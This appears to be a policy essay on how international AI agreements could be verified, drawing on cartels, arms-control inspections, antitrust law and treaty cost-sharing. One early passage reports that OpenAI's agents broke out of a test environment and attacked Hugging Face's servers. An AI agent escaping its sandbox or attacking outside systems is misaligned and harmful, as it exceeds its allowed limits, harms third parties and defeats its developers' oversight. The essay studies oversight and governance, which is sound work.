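Monitoring costs least when someone notices violations without having to look for them. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) uses this idea to explain why some treaties create a central monitoring system while others rely on complaints. In her theory, the choice depends on whether the victims of a violation can detect it cheaply and whether their governments share their interest in stopping it.

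In international trade, an exporter soon notices when a foreign country imposes an illegal tariff on its goods, and its own government generally wants to help. Trade agreements can therefore rely on complaints rather than inspectors. People downwind of air pollution can't tell which country produced it, so European governments had to set up a shared measuring network. Victims of human rights abuses know what happened, but the government that should take up their case is often the violator.

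A secret training run would harm, among others, the companies and states that kept to the agreement. Some evidence of it might reach them at little cost, because they compete with the violator for researchers, buy from the same chip makers and test its products. If a company released a model much better than its declared compute could explain, a competitor would notice.

But by the time B releases a suspicious model, it may be too late for A to respond. B could also use the model only inside its own laboratories, where no competitor would see it. And a better model might come from a better algorithm rather than forbidden computing. A can use this kind of evidence to decide where to inspect, but it still needs inspectors.

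Victims are more useful for monitoring when an AI system harms someone outside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, which happened days after the intrusion was contained. Nobody had to pay Hugging Face to watch for intruders, since it was protecting its own servers. But it could only detect the attack on itself, not the training and testing that led to it.

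### How cartels check their members

Cartels offer some of the best evidence on monitoring by competitors. Their members agree to restrict sales and keep prices high, but each can profit by secretly selling more, and no court will enforce the agreement. In the early 1990s, five producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, divided the world market into quotas. They reported their sales every month to one member, Ajinomoto of Japan, which compiled the figures. A company that had exceeded its quota at the end of the year was supposed to compensate those that had fallen short by buying lysine from them.

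*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) explains how such a system can work when no company can see another's true sales. Each company pays the others based on the sales it reports, so it gains less by undercutting them. The payments also give it a reason to underreport. In the paper's model, low total reports make the cartel more likely to collapse into a price war, and the fear of losing future profits keeps the reports honest. The paper finds that this arrangement fits the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels well.

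AI companies could copy part of this. An agreement could give each company a quota of chip-hours, and a company that exceeded its quota could either give up the excess from its next quarter's quota or pay the others for it. Small violations would then have a modest remedy, which would also make deliberate inattention less likely. The companies would still need a way to check reported chip-hours, because a developer could leave out those used in a secret run.

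The comparison with the lysine cartel fails, as Becker's trade-off did, if a violation could win the race. A lysine producer that oversold one year could make up for it by buying from the others the next, and it cared about profits for many years to come. No later purchase would undo a decisive lead, and a company that had one might not need its rivals' cooperation again. Cartel members also had a rough check on one another, because a company that lost customers could suspect that someone was undercutting it, but a training run that produces nothing for sale takes no customers from rivals.

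Researchers also know about cartels mostly from the ones that authorities caught. In the lysine cartel, an executive at Archer Daniels Midland secretly recorded the members' meetings for the FBI. Competition law would complicate an agreement between AI companies even if its purpose was safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise many antitrust problems.

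### The request for tools

Penington signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

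The letter had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz reproduced it, and more than 1,300 by the time the Institute for Progress published its proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify that everyone is slowing down.

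By an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Signing requires very little, so these figures don't show which company would pay most for monitoring. The text doesn't commit any of the companies to contribute money, as one would expect for a public good, because everyone can sincerely want the tools and still hope that someone else will pay for them.

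### What governments and donors spend now

The most specific spending estimate comes from Milton, who writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5–10 million, has been spent to date on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counts fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers worldwide. Milton discloses that he runs Amodo, a British engineering company that works on verification and would benefit from more funding. But the Institute for Progress also describes a tiny field, with "barely 50 people" even by some optimistic measures, and that count may include non-engineers.

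£15 million is about $20 million at recent exchange rates, or 2% of the $1 billion that the thirty-site budget assumed for development. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest about $20 million every quarter of an hour in 2026.

Some verification work is already being piloted. Amodo is building a system that records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the chips' computations, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so other developers can learn from them for free.

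Philanthropy funds some of the field. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* describes Longview Philanthropy's plan to distribute $2–10 million for chip-based methods, which could help verify agreements, enforce export controls and protect models from theft. The round has since closed. *Funders* lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for Epoch AI's public data-centre tracker. Anyone can use the tracker, including governments that did not help fund it.

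Related subjects receive larger sums. ARIA, a British government research agency, has nearly £50 million for its Scaling Trust programme, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Scaling Trust*. The programme aims for AI agents to coordinate, negotiate and verify with one another on people's behalf, which is a different task from checking whether a state has kept a treaty. The skills may overlap somewhat, since ARIA's *Scaling Trust* lists Amodo's design business among the partners building the programme's testing ground.

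Rival AI companies sometimes pay for shared safety research. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that £27 million was available for a project on making AI systems act as intended. Its supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as several governments and foundations. Companies are probably more willing to fund alignment research than treaty verification because they can use it in their own products straight away, whereas they can't use a verification device until a rival agrees to be checked.

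Doubt about whether there will ever be an agreement makes free-riding worse. Suppose the five states in the earlier example see only a one-in-four chance of an agreement that needs the tools. Detection is then worth an average of $10 million to each state, so none will spend anything, though together they should still spend $16 million. Milton blames the lack of funding on a first-mover problem and a bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that someone else will act. In this example, funding also falls short, even though no state misjudges what the others will do.

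A donor would probably do more good now than after an agreement begins, because there is hardly any other spending for a gift to displace. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if someone makes a serious effort, and that early research would reduce the cost of later agreements.

Milton wants the British government to go first, and argues that even a £10 million project would put the country in the lead. His proposal includes a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, early grants for outside groups and joint experiments with other governments. He expects Britain to gain diplomatic influence and a new industry. These would also be private benefits, and they might persuade one government to pay for research that helps everyone.

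The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of the US government, AI companies and philanthropists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, would lead it jointly with industry. Equipment would be one of the larger expenses. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. The consortium would therefore ask companies to lend or donate hardware. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify all the work.

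The institute also wants public research agencies to pay for prototypes and basic science, because the work is too far from commercial use for industry to do alone. It cites Project Vela as a precedent, the American research programme for verifying compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

One of its proposals is a contest designed to give teams a competitor's private incentive to look hard for violations. Teams from companies or national AI institutes would each run a small cluster of chips under mock agreements. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved another had broken one. The detection methods they developed could later help parties that had never entered the contest.

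## Secrets and biased findings when a competitor inspects

A competitor may pay for inspections that nobody else would fund, but the party it inspects has reasons to keep it out. The case against letting state A inspect state B's data centres has four premises:

1. Access reveals secrets that A can use against B.
2. A false or exaggerated finding hurts B, and A gains from that.
3. Every extra inspection that A demands raises B's costs.
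4. Other states can't tell an honest finding from a self-serving one.

These problems don't always mean that B should refuse A's inspectors or that other states should ignore A's reports. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile plants while still aiming missiles at each other.

### How access can rule out an agreement

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom make one. A state could prove that it was complying by letting in the other side's inspectors, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain the rarity. But inspectors learn about more than compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

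Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma give a simplified version. Deterring B takes a detection probability of at least 50%. A gets 3 while the agreement lasts and 1 from an ordinary race. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch every violation would also give A secrets worth s in a race, and that less thorough inspections would give it proportionally less. With a detection probability of p, A gets 1 + sp by starting a race with B's secrets in hand. A keeps the agreement only if

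1 + sp ≤ 3, or p ≤ 2/s

If s is 3, B can safely accept inspections that detect up to 67% of violations, so any detection rate between 50% and 67% satisfies both states. If s is 5, B's safe limit is 40%, which is below the 50% that the other state needs, so no detection rate satisfies both.

Satellites change this, because A gets the information they provide with or without an agreement. If satellites alone catch 30% of violations, inspectors need to add only 20 percentage points. B's safe limit rises to 30% + 2/s, which is 70% when s is 5, and an agreement becomes possible again.

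In Coe and Vaynman's full model, two states can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not leave A worse off. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as A and B can. But they treat the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. At the prices Gan assumed, monitoring could be unaffordable even if it revealed no secrets.

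Much of their evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Britain resisted inspections, and much of what it wanted to hide was weakness. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

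A company or state that is behind in AI could have a similar reason to refuse inspectors, while the leader would refuse them to protect its methods.

Coe and Vaynman picked their cases for variety and didn't test every negotiation that failed. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks on each side can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side to accept.

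### Which technologies suffer most

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed 24 military technologies on two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely a monitor has to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets the monitor will see.

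| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements faced few information problems | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements relied on spying or restricted the inspectors |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

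Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into this category during the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times to ban such weapons and failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems.

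Civilian and military nuclear plants are just as hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that some disclosure could benefit West Germany, because inspections could convince Moscow that the country wasn't building a bomb and give Moscow less reason to attack.

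Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves, and only two ever reached the most favourable corner of their table. The table is a good guide to what negotiators will argue about, but weaker evidence of whether a particular negotiation will fail.

### Data centres

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that only the inner workings of an AI system could show whether it was military or civilian, and that states will refuse to reveal those because they use the same technology everywhere.

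An agreement limiting the size of training runs would expose fewer secrets, because the inspecting competitor needs to know how much compute a run used but not what the model is for. Satellites can find large data centers, but nobody outside can tell whether one is doing a single prohibited run or a thousand permitted ones.

A War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits notes that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor with records of chips, connections and network traffic could learn how fast the inspected country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how its best laboratory organises training.

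B could reduce the exposure by rearranging its work. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreements of the 1970s, which succeeded after a similar proposal failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes in the rockets. The Soviet Union had begun putting military missiles in silos while launching spacecraft from well-known pads, so the two no longer looked alike.

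A and B could create such a difference deliberately by doing all large training runs at declared sites with no military or customer work. Inspectors there would see fewer unrelated secrets. B would lose the freedom to move chips between jobs, and A would have to accept some closed military sites. If each closed site were limited to 10,000 chips, one site would need about 290 days for the run that takes 30,000 chips 97 days. A could roughly check the limit from a site's power and cooling, but would still have to make sure B wasn't linking several closed sites together.

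Another option, which Vaynman and Volpe suggest, is to restrict what states do with AI instead of what they build. A would then need much less access, but it could respond only after the harm had occurred. That defeats the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent a decisive lead.

### Iraq's refusals

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters, according to Coe and Vaynman, who cite the political scientist Gregory Koblentz.

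Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites connected with Saddam's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to enter them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, before the United States invaded in 2003, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

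Baker and colleagues noted that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of cheating. The strength of that evidence depends on who the inspectors are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is violating the agreement, and that a violator would refuse access 90% of the time. If a compliant B would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 49%. If B fears A's inspectors so much that it would refuse 60% of the time even when complying, a refusal raises the chance to only 7%.

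### When to believe a competitor's accusation

The same arithmetic applies to A's reports. Suppose again that B has a 5% chance of violating the agreement, and that A reports 80% of violations. When B is complying, A still accuses it 10% of the time, through honest mistakes, exaggeration or invention. In 1,000 inspections, A would report 40 of the 50 violations and make 95 false accusations in the 950 cases of compliance. Only 40 of its 135 accusations, about 30%, would be right.

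If A made false accusations 1% of the time, it would make fewer than ten of them, and about 81% of its reports would be right.

| Monitor | Violations it reports | Compliant parties it accuses | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Careful monitor | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| Monitor that requires more proof | 60% | 1% | 76% |
| Ally of B | 40% | 0.5% | 81% |

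The ratio between the two rates determines how much to trust an accusation. B's ally misses most violations, but its accusations against B are as believable as the careful monitor's.

A clean report from a competitor can be more reassuring than one from a careful monitor. If A searched hard enough to report 95% of violations, but also accused B 10% of the time when B was complying, a clean report from A would leave only a 0.3% chance of a violation, compared with about 1% after a clean report from the careful monitor. Other states may therefore have good reason to value a rival's inspection when it finds nothing.

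The effect on deterrence depends on who responds to violations. If other states impose sanctions only when an accusation is more likely right than wrong, A has to keep its false accusations below about 4%. At 10%, they would ignore its true accusations as well. A can still restart its own training without convincing anyone, so its credibility matters less in an agreement between two states than in a larger one.

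False accusations also make compliance less rewarding. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false accusations wouldn't change their results, but that a high rate makes agreements harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, if every accusation ended the agreement, a 10% rate would lower B's payoff for complying from 3 to 2.8. B would still comply, because its payoff for cheating would be only 1.8 if A catches 80% of violations. Other states would stop believing A's accusations long before B gave up on the agreement.

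A doesn't always gain from lying, either. If an accusation releases both states from their promises, they race, and A's payoff falls from 3 to 1. A gains only when the consequences fall on B alone, as with sanctions or a one-year ban on large training runs. Stronger penalties for violations therefore also create a stronger motive for false reports.

B can answer a false accusation by opening its records, but that gives A the secrets B was protecting. A could make a false accusation to get them.

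### Asking for more inspections

Stopping a data centre with 100,000 chips for one day would cost B about $4.8 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Sending ten inspectors to a suspected site would cost A perhaps $100,000–290,000, based on the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 figures adjusted for inflation. If each visit stopped the chips for a day, A could make B lose many times what A spent.

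But an honest monitor also asks for more inspections, so its motives can be hard to judge. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they would also have created chances to spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They didn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

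The difference between three and seven inspections a year may have mattered less for detection than the dispute suggests. If 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 6% chance of visiting any given one under the Soviet offer and a 14% chance under the American one. Both are well below the 40% that deterred B in the inspection game. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better under either offer.

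Making inspections reciprocal discourages states from making insincere demands. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see under the same terms, including stealth technology and industrial processes, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections.

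If inspections are reciprocal, A must host them as well as conduct them, and hosting would have been the larger expense under START. Reciprocity also protects the two sides unequally if one has more to hide.

Another remedy is to make A pay for B's lost computing whenever an inspection finds nothing. A $200,000 visit that stopped the chips for a day would then cost A $5 million. If A decided case by case whether to inspect, this increase would multiply B's violations by 25 in the inspection game, provided a missed violation were still worse for A than paying for a visit. The charge is much safer if the agreement guarantees a certain number of inspections.

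### Limiting what inspectors see

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection and name the site, but the inspectors come from the treaty's own organisation. The host can protect its secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and have samples tested only for the chemicals listed in the treaty. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it withholds is unrelated to a violation. The organisation's council can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop a frivolous or abusive request.

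Business interests partly shaped these rules. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but civilian industries throughout the economy use chemistry, and Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has little track record in the disputes its drafters designed it for.

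Random selection would suit data centres. Suppose B has 100 halls of chips and A's inspectors may choose any ten to enter. If a prohibited run uses 30 halls, the inspectors have a 98% chance of entering at least one of them, while B keeps 90 halls closed. If the run uses only three halls, the chance falls to 27%. Even in the right hall, the inspectors might not recognise the run, especially if B has logged off the computers. Anything B is allowed to cover to protect a secret could also hide evidence of a violation.

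### Making findings easier to trust

A and B can agree in advance on what counts as evidence of a violation, and require A to show it to the other states. Strict rules would leave A less room to exaggerate. If they cut false accusations from 10% to 1% but also cut the share of violations reported from 80% to 60%, accusations would be right 76% of the time instead of 30%. But findings would take longer, which uses up the response window, and more violations would be missed. If A learned about a secret run from a spy or an intercepted message, showing the evidence could also reveal the source to B. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma, in which disclosing one violation makes the next one harder to detect.

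Mixed teams reduce the influence of any one state. Suppose three inspectors judge independently, each reporting 80% of violations and wrongly accusing 10% of compliant parties, as A does, and a finding needs two votes. The team would report about 90% of violations and accuse fewer than 3% of compliant parties, so 63% of its accusations would be right. Inspectors who look at the same evidence, or whose governments share an interest in B's failure, aren't independent, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence. A mixed team also needs more staff and exposes B's secrets to more governments.

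A neutral body could see everything and tell A only whether B had complied, which in principle removes the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the body to report violations and to keep out their rival's spies, and the reported CIA activity in Iraq took place inside UN inspections. The body would need counterintelligence staff as well as inspectors, and it wouldn't have a competitor's own incentive to search thoroughly. Challenge inspections might solve that last problem, because the suspicious rival chooses the site and the neutral inspectors visit it.

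A War on the Rocks article describes a similar arrangement for AI. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use from laboratories and cloud companies, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. Many of the relevant chips are in other countries, so the secretariat would also need those countries' cooperation.

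### Devices that report only compliance

A device can do part of a neutral body's work if it shows only whether B kept a rule. For the 1987 missile treaty, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted this because the sensor and the narrower inspections gave them enough transparency at a much lower risk to their own secrets.

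War on the Rocks proposes "filterability" as the test for AI monitoring. Under this test, evidence of compliance should be separable from all other information, and the monitored party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Network fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to meet this test, but nobody knows whether they would withstand a determined state.

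Even a simple compliance signal can reveal other information over time. A series of reports on chip use might show how often B's laboratory runs experiments or how often its machines fail. A could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power records. It could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so B has to consider what today's reports might eventually reveal.

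B could limit the leak by having the device send one yes-or-no answer on the first day of each month, whatever happened in between. A would learn nothing about timing within the month, but it might wait up to a month to hear about a prohibited run. That delay is tolerable if the run takes 97 days, but it would be far too long for the agreements Aarne and Petrie considered, in which a state might need to respond within hours.

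### When the competitors are companies

American AI companies that inspected one another would face a legal problem that national governments don't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without considering any justification. These include price fixing and simple limits on output. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

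The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output. A court that saw it that way would probably reject even a compelling safety justification. Companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own development schedules would be in a much better legal position.

Inspections also risk revealing commercial secrets. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by US antitrust agencies that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. An inspector from a rival AI company might learn how much compute the host has, what it is training and when it plans to release the result. Quotas on chip-hours, like the lysine cartel's sales quotas, would require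 companies to exchange such figures routinely.

Cases about pricing software suggest how courts might treat information sharing between AI companies. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two US appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. In the European Union, exchanging information can be enough for a case even without a formal agreement. AI companies could reduce the antitrust risk by sending their records to an outside body that told the others only whether each had complied, but they would still have to defend the agreement to limit training.

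*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called this "moat-digging". He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

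Some lawyers are also relaxed about existing antitrust law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further, saying that agreements to prevent catastrophes are lawful because they increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. But Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined European carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The equivalent for AI would be a joint safety standard that companies secretly agreed not to exceed.

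A court may have to settle some of the antitrust questions. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate about whether existing law was enough.

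A company can avoid most of these problems by inviting an outside evaluator. Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. The evaluator has no rival product to promote, but the company can decide how much of the evaluator's report to make public.

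## How states divide the cost of verification

In the budget for thirty data centres, the monitored parties pay more than half of the $4.5 billion annual cost by default. A treaty can divide the cost differently, and existing treaties mostly divide theirs by combining a few simple rules.

### Five rules

1. Each party pays for the inspections it carries out. A state that has to pay for a visit will ask whether the visit is worth the money, and rivals don't have to send each other cheques.
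2. The monitored party pays. It controls much of the cost, because it decides how many sites to run and how easy they are to inspect.
3. The party that creates the risk pays. There would be nothing to verify without its activity, and the charge gives it a reason to do less.
4. Those who benefit pay, in proportion to their gain. If the agreement is worth more than it costs in total, nobody pays more than it is worth to them.
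5. Those able to pay do, usually according to national income. Monitoring in a poor country then doesn't depend on that country's treasury.

For the last rule, many international bodies use the scale that the UN General Assembly sets for the UN's budget. The scale starts from national income, allows for debt, and reduces the rates of countries where income per person is below average. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

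Two difficult cases show how much the rules differ. In the first, a very poor state hosts one of the thirty data centres, which a foreign company owns and uses. In the second, state A leads in AI and has 24 of the sites, while state B has the other six. Each site costs $150 million a year to monitor, the average in the earlier budget.

| Who pays | Poor host of one site | A, with 24 of 30 sites |
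|---|---|---|
| Each party, for its own inspections | Nothing | $900 million |
| The monitored party | $150 million | $3.6 billion |
| Whoever creates the risk | Nothing, if the company pays | $3.6 billion |
| Those who benefit | Depends on its gain | $2.25 billion, if A and B gain equally |
| Those able to pay, on the UN scale | $45,000–450,000 | At most $990 million |

If each party pays for the inspections it conducts, B pays four times as much as A because A has four times as many sites to inspect. A could raise B's costs further by building more sites.

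If the monitored party pays, the poor country hosting the site would owe $150 million a year for a facility it does not own. It could pass the charge on to the company that owns the facility, but the company might then move its chips to a country outside the agreement. Charging whoever creates the risk would bill the company directly, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure risk. Counting chips is simple, but a site that only answers users' questions would pay as much as one with the same number of chips that trains frontier models.

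Charging the parties that benefit tempts them to understate their gains. It is also an odd way to treat the poor host, whose people may have as much to lose from a disaster as A's people but far less money to spend on preventing one. The UN scale solves the poor host's problem almost completely, provided enough rich states join to pay the rest.

None of the rules divides the disclosure cost. A has the most secrets to lose, and shielding 24 sites would cost it about $6 billion if each cost as much as the work around Magna. If the treaty treated shielding as a shared expense, B would help pay to protect A's secrets from B. B might still prefer this to having no agreement, even though it sounds absurd.

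### When the division decides whether there is an agreement

In Gan's model of a pause, each state gains 1.5 by cooperating and pays 27 for each unit of monitoring. Suppose instead that the price is 13.5 for A and 54 for B, as one would expect if B had four times as many sites to watch. At the start of the pause, the two states need 0.0319 findings a month to deter cheating, which costs A 0.43 and B 1.72. B's cost exceeds its gain of 1.5, so it refuses to sign.

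But the agreement is still worth having, because the two states together would gain 3.0 and spend 2.15. Both gain by signing if A pays B an upfront transfer of between 0.22 and 1.07.

| Arrangement | A's net gain | B's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own costs | 1.07 | −0.22 | B refuses |
| A transfers 0.65 to B | 0.42 | 0.42 | Both sign |
| A pays for everything | −0.65 | 1.50 | A refuses |
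| B pays for everything | 1.50 | −0.65 | B refuses |

State A has to pay between 30% and 70% of the total, so many divisions would work, including an even split. Having each state pay its own costs would require no negotiation, but it wouldn't work because A's own costs are only 20% of the total.

The transfer doesn't sustain the agreement for long. Monitoring gets more expensive as the response window shrinks, so B needs a larger transfer each month while A has less to spare. After 12 months, B would need about 0.90, which is the most A could give without being worse off under the agreement. With a price of 27 for both states, the agreement lasted almost 19 months.

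An upfront payment doesn't make cheating more attractive to B, which keeps the money whatever it does next, but A risks paying for nothing if both states end up racing anyway. Instalments would give B a further reason to comply, because it would lose the later ones if A caught it cheating. They would also give A something to gain from the agreement's collapse, since its payments would stop.

B also has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If its true price were 27, it would sign without a transfer, but by claiming 54 it could get a transfer of at least 0.22. A could protect itself by supplying equipment or satellite images instead of cash, which would lower B's price without giving B money to spend on chips.

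### Charging the inspected state

Under START, the host state paid for everything once inspectors crossed its border. This was tolerable because both superpowers were rich and each hosted the other's inspectors, so their costs largely balanced. The costs would balance less well between a state with 24 sites and a state with six.

Iraq is the clearest case of a monitored party paying the full cost of verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for the cost of the inspections, and the UN later took 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales to fund them. Iraq had lost the war and had no say in these terms. States that can refuse to sign an agreement are unlikely to accept them.

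The Chemical Weapons Convention charges the state that creates the risk. Under Articles IV and V, a state that possesses chemical weapons, or the factories that made them, pays to destroy them and to have inspectors verify the destruction, unless the treaty's executive council decides otherwise. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), pays for inspections of ordinary chemical plants from its common budget, to which all members contribute.

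The possessors' payments fell as they destroyed their weapons. For 2025, the organisation budgeted €80,016,754 in contributions from all members and €71,449 in reimbursements from possessors, less than 0.1 per cent of the members' contributions (OPCW, 2024). It had verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile in July 2023, but it still had to inspect industrial plants and investigate accusations. An inspectorate that relies on charges for dangerous activity therefore loses income as it succeeds in ending that activity.

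A state that possesses weapons may also be unable to pay. Western governments helped to fund Russia's plants for destroying chemical weapons in the 2000s. Syria is a harder case because its new government inherited undeclared weapons from the Assad regime, which fell in December 2024. The OPCW's head said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that Syria still had to declare and destroy the weapons, although its foreign minister had confirmed that the country lacked the means. He asked other members for voluntary contributions.

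Syria also had to protect the inspectors, which meant clearing mines, securing roads and arranging medical evacuation. It needed several months to do this at five high-priority sites in the north-west, where the inspectors expected to find evidence of the secret programme, so they planned visits to 17 sites around Damascus that were easier to secure. Syria's lack of money therefore affected which evidence the inspectors saw first.

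Other members eventually accepted more of the cost. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Republic of Korea welcomed the first-time inclusion of a Syria Special Fund in the organisation's proposed budget. Syria began destroying the newly found munitions in August 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

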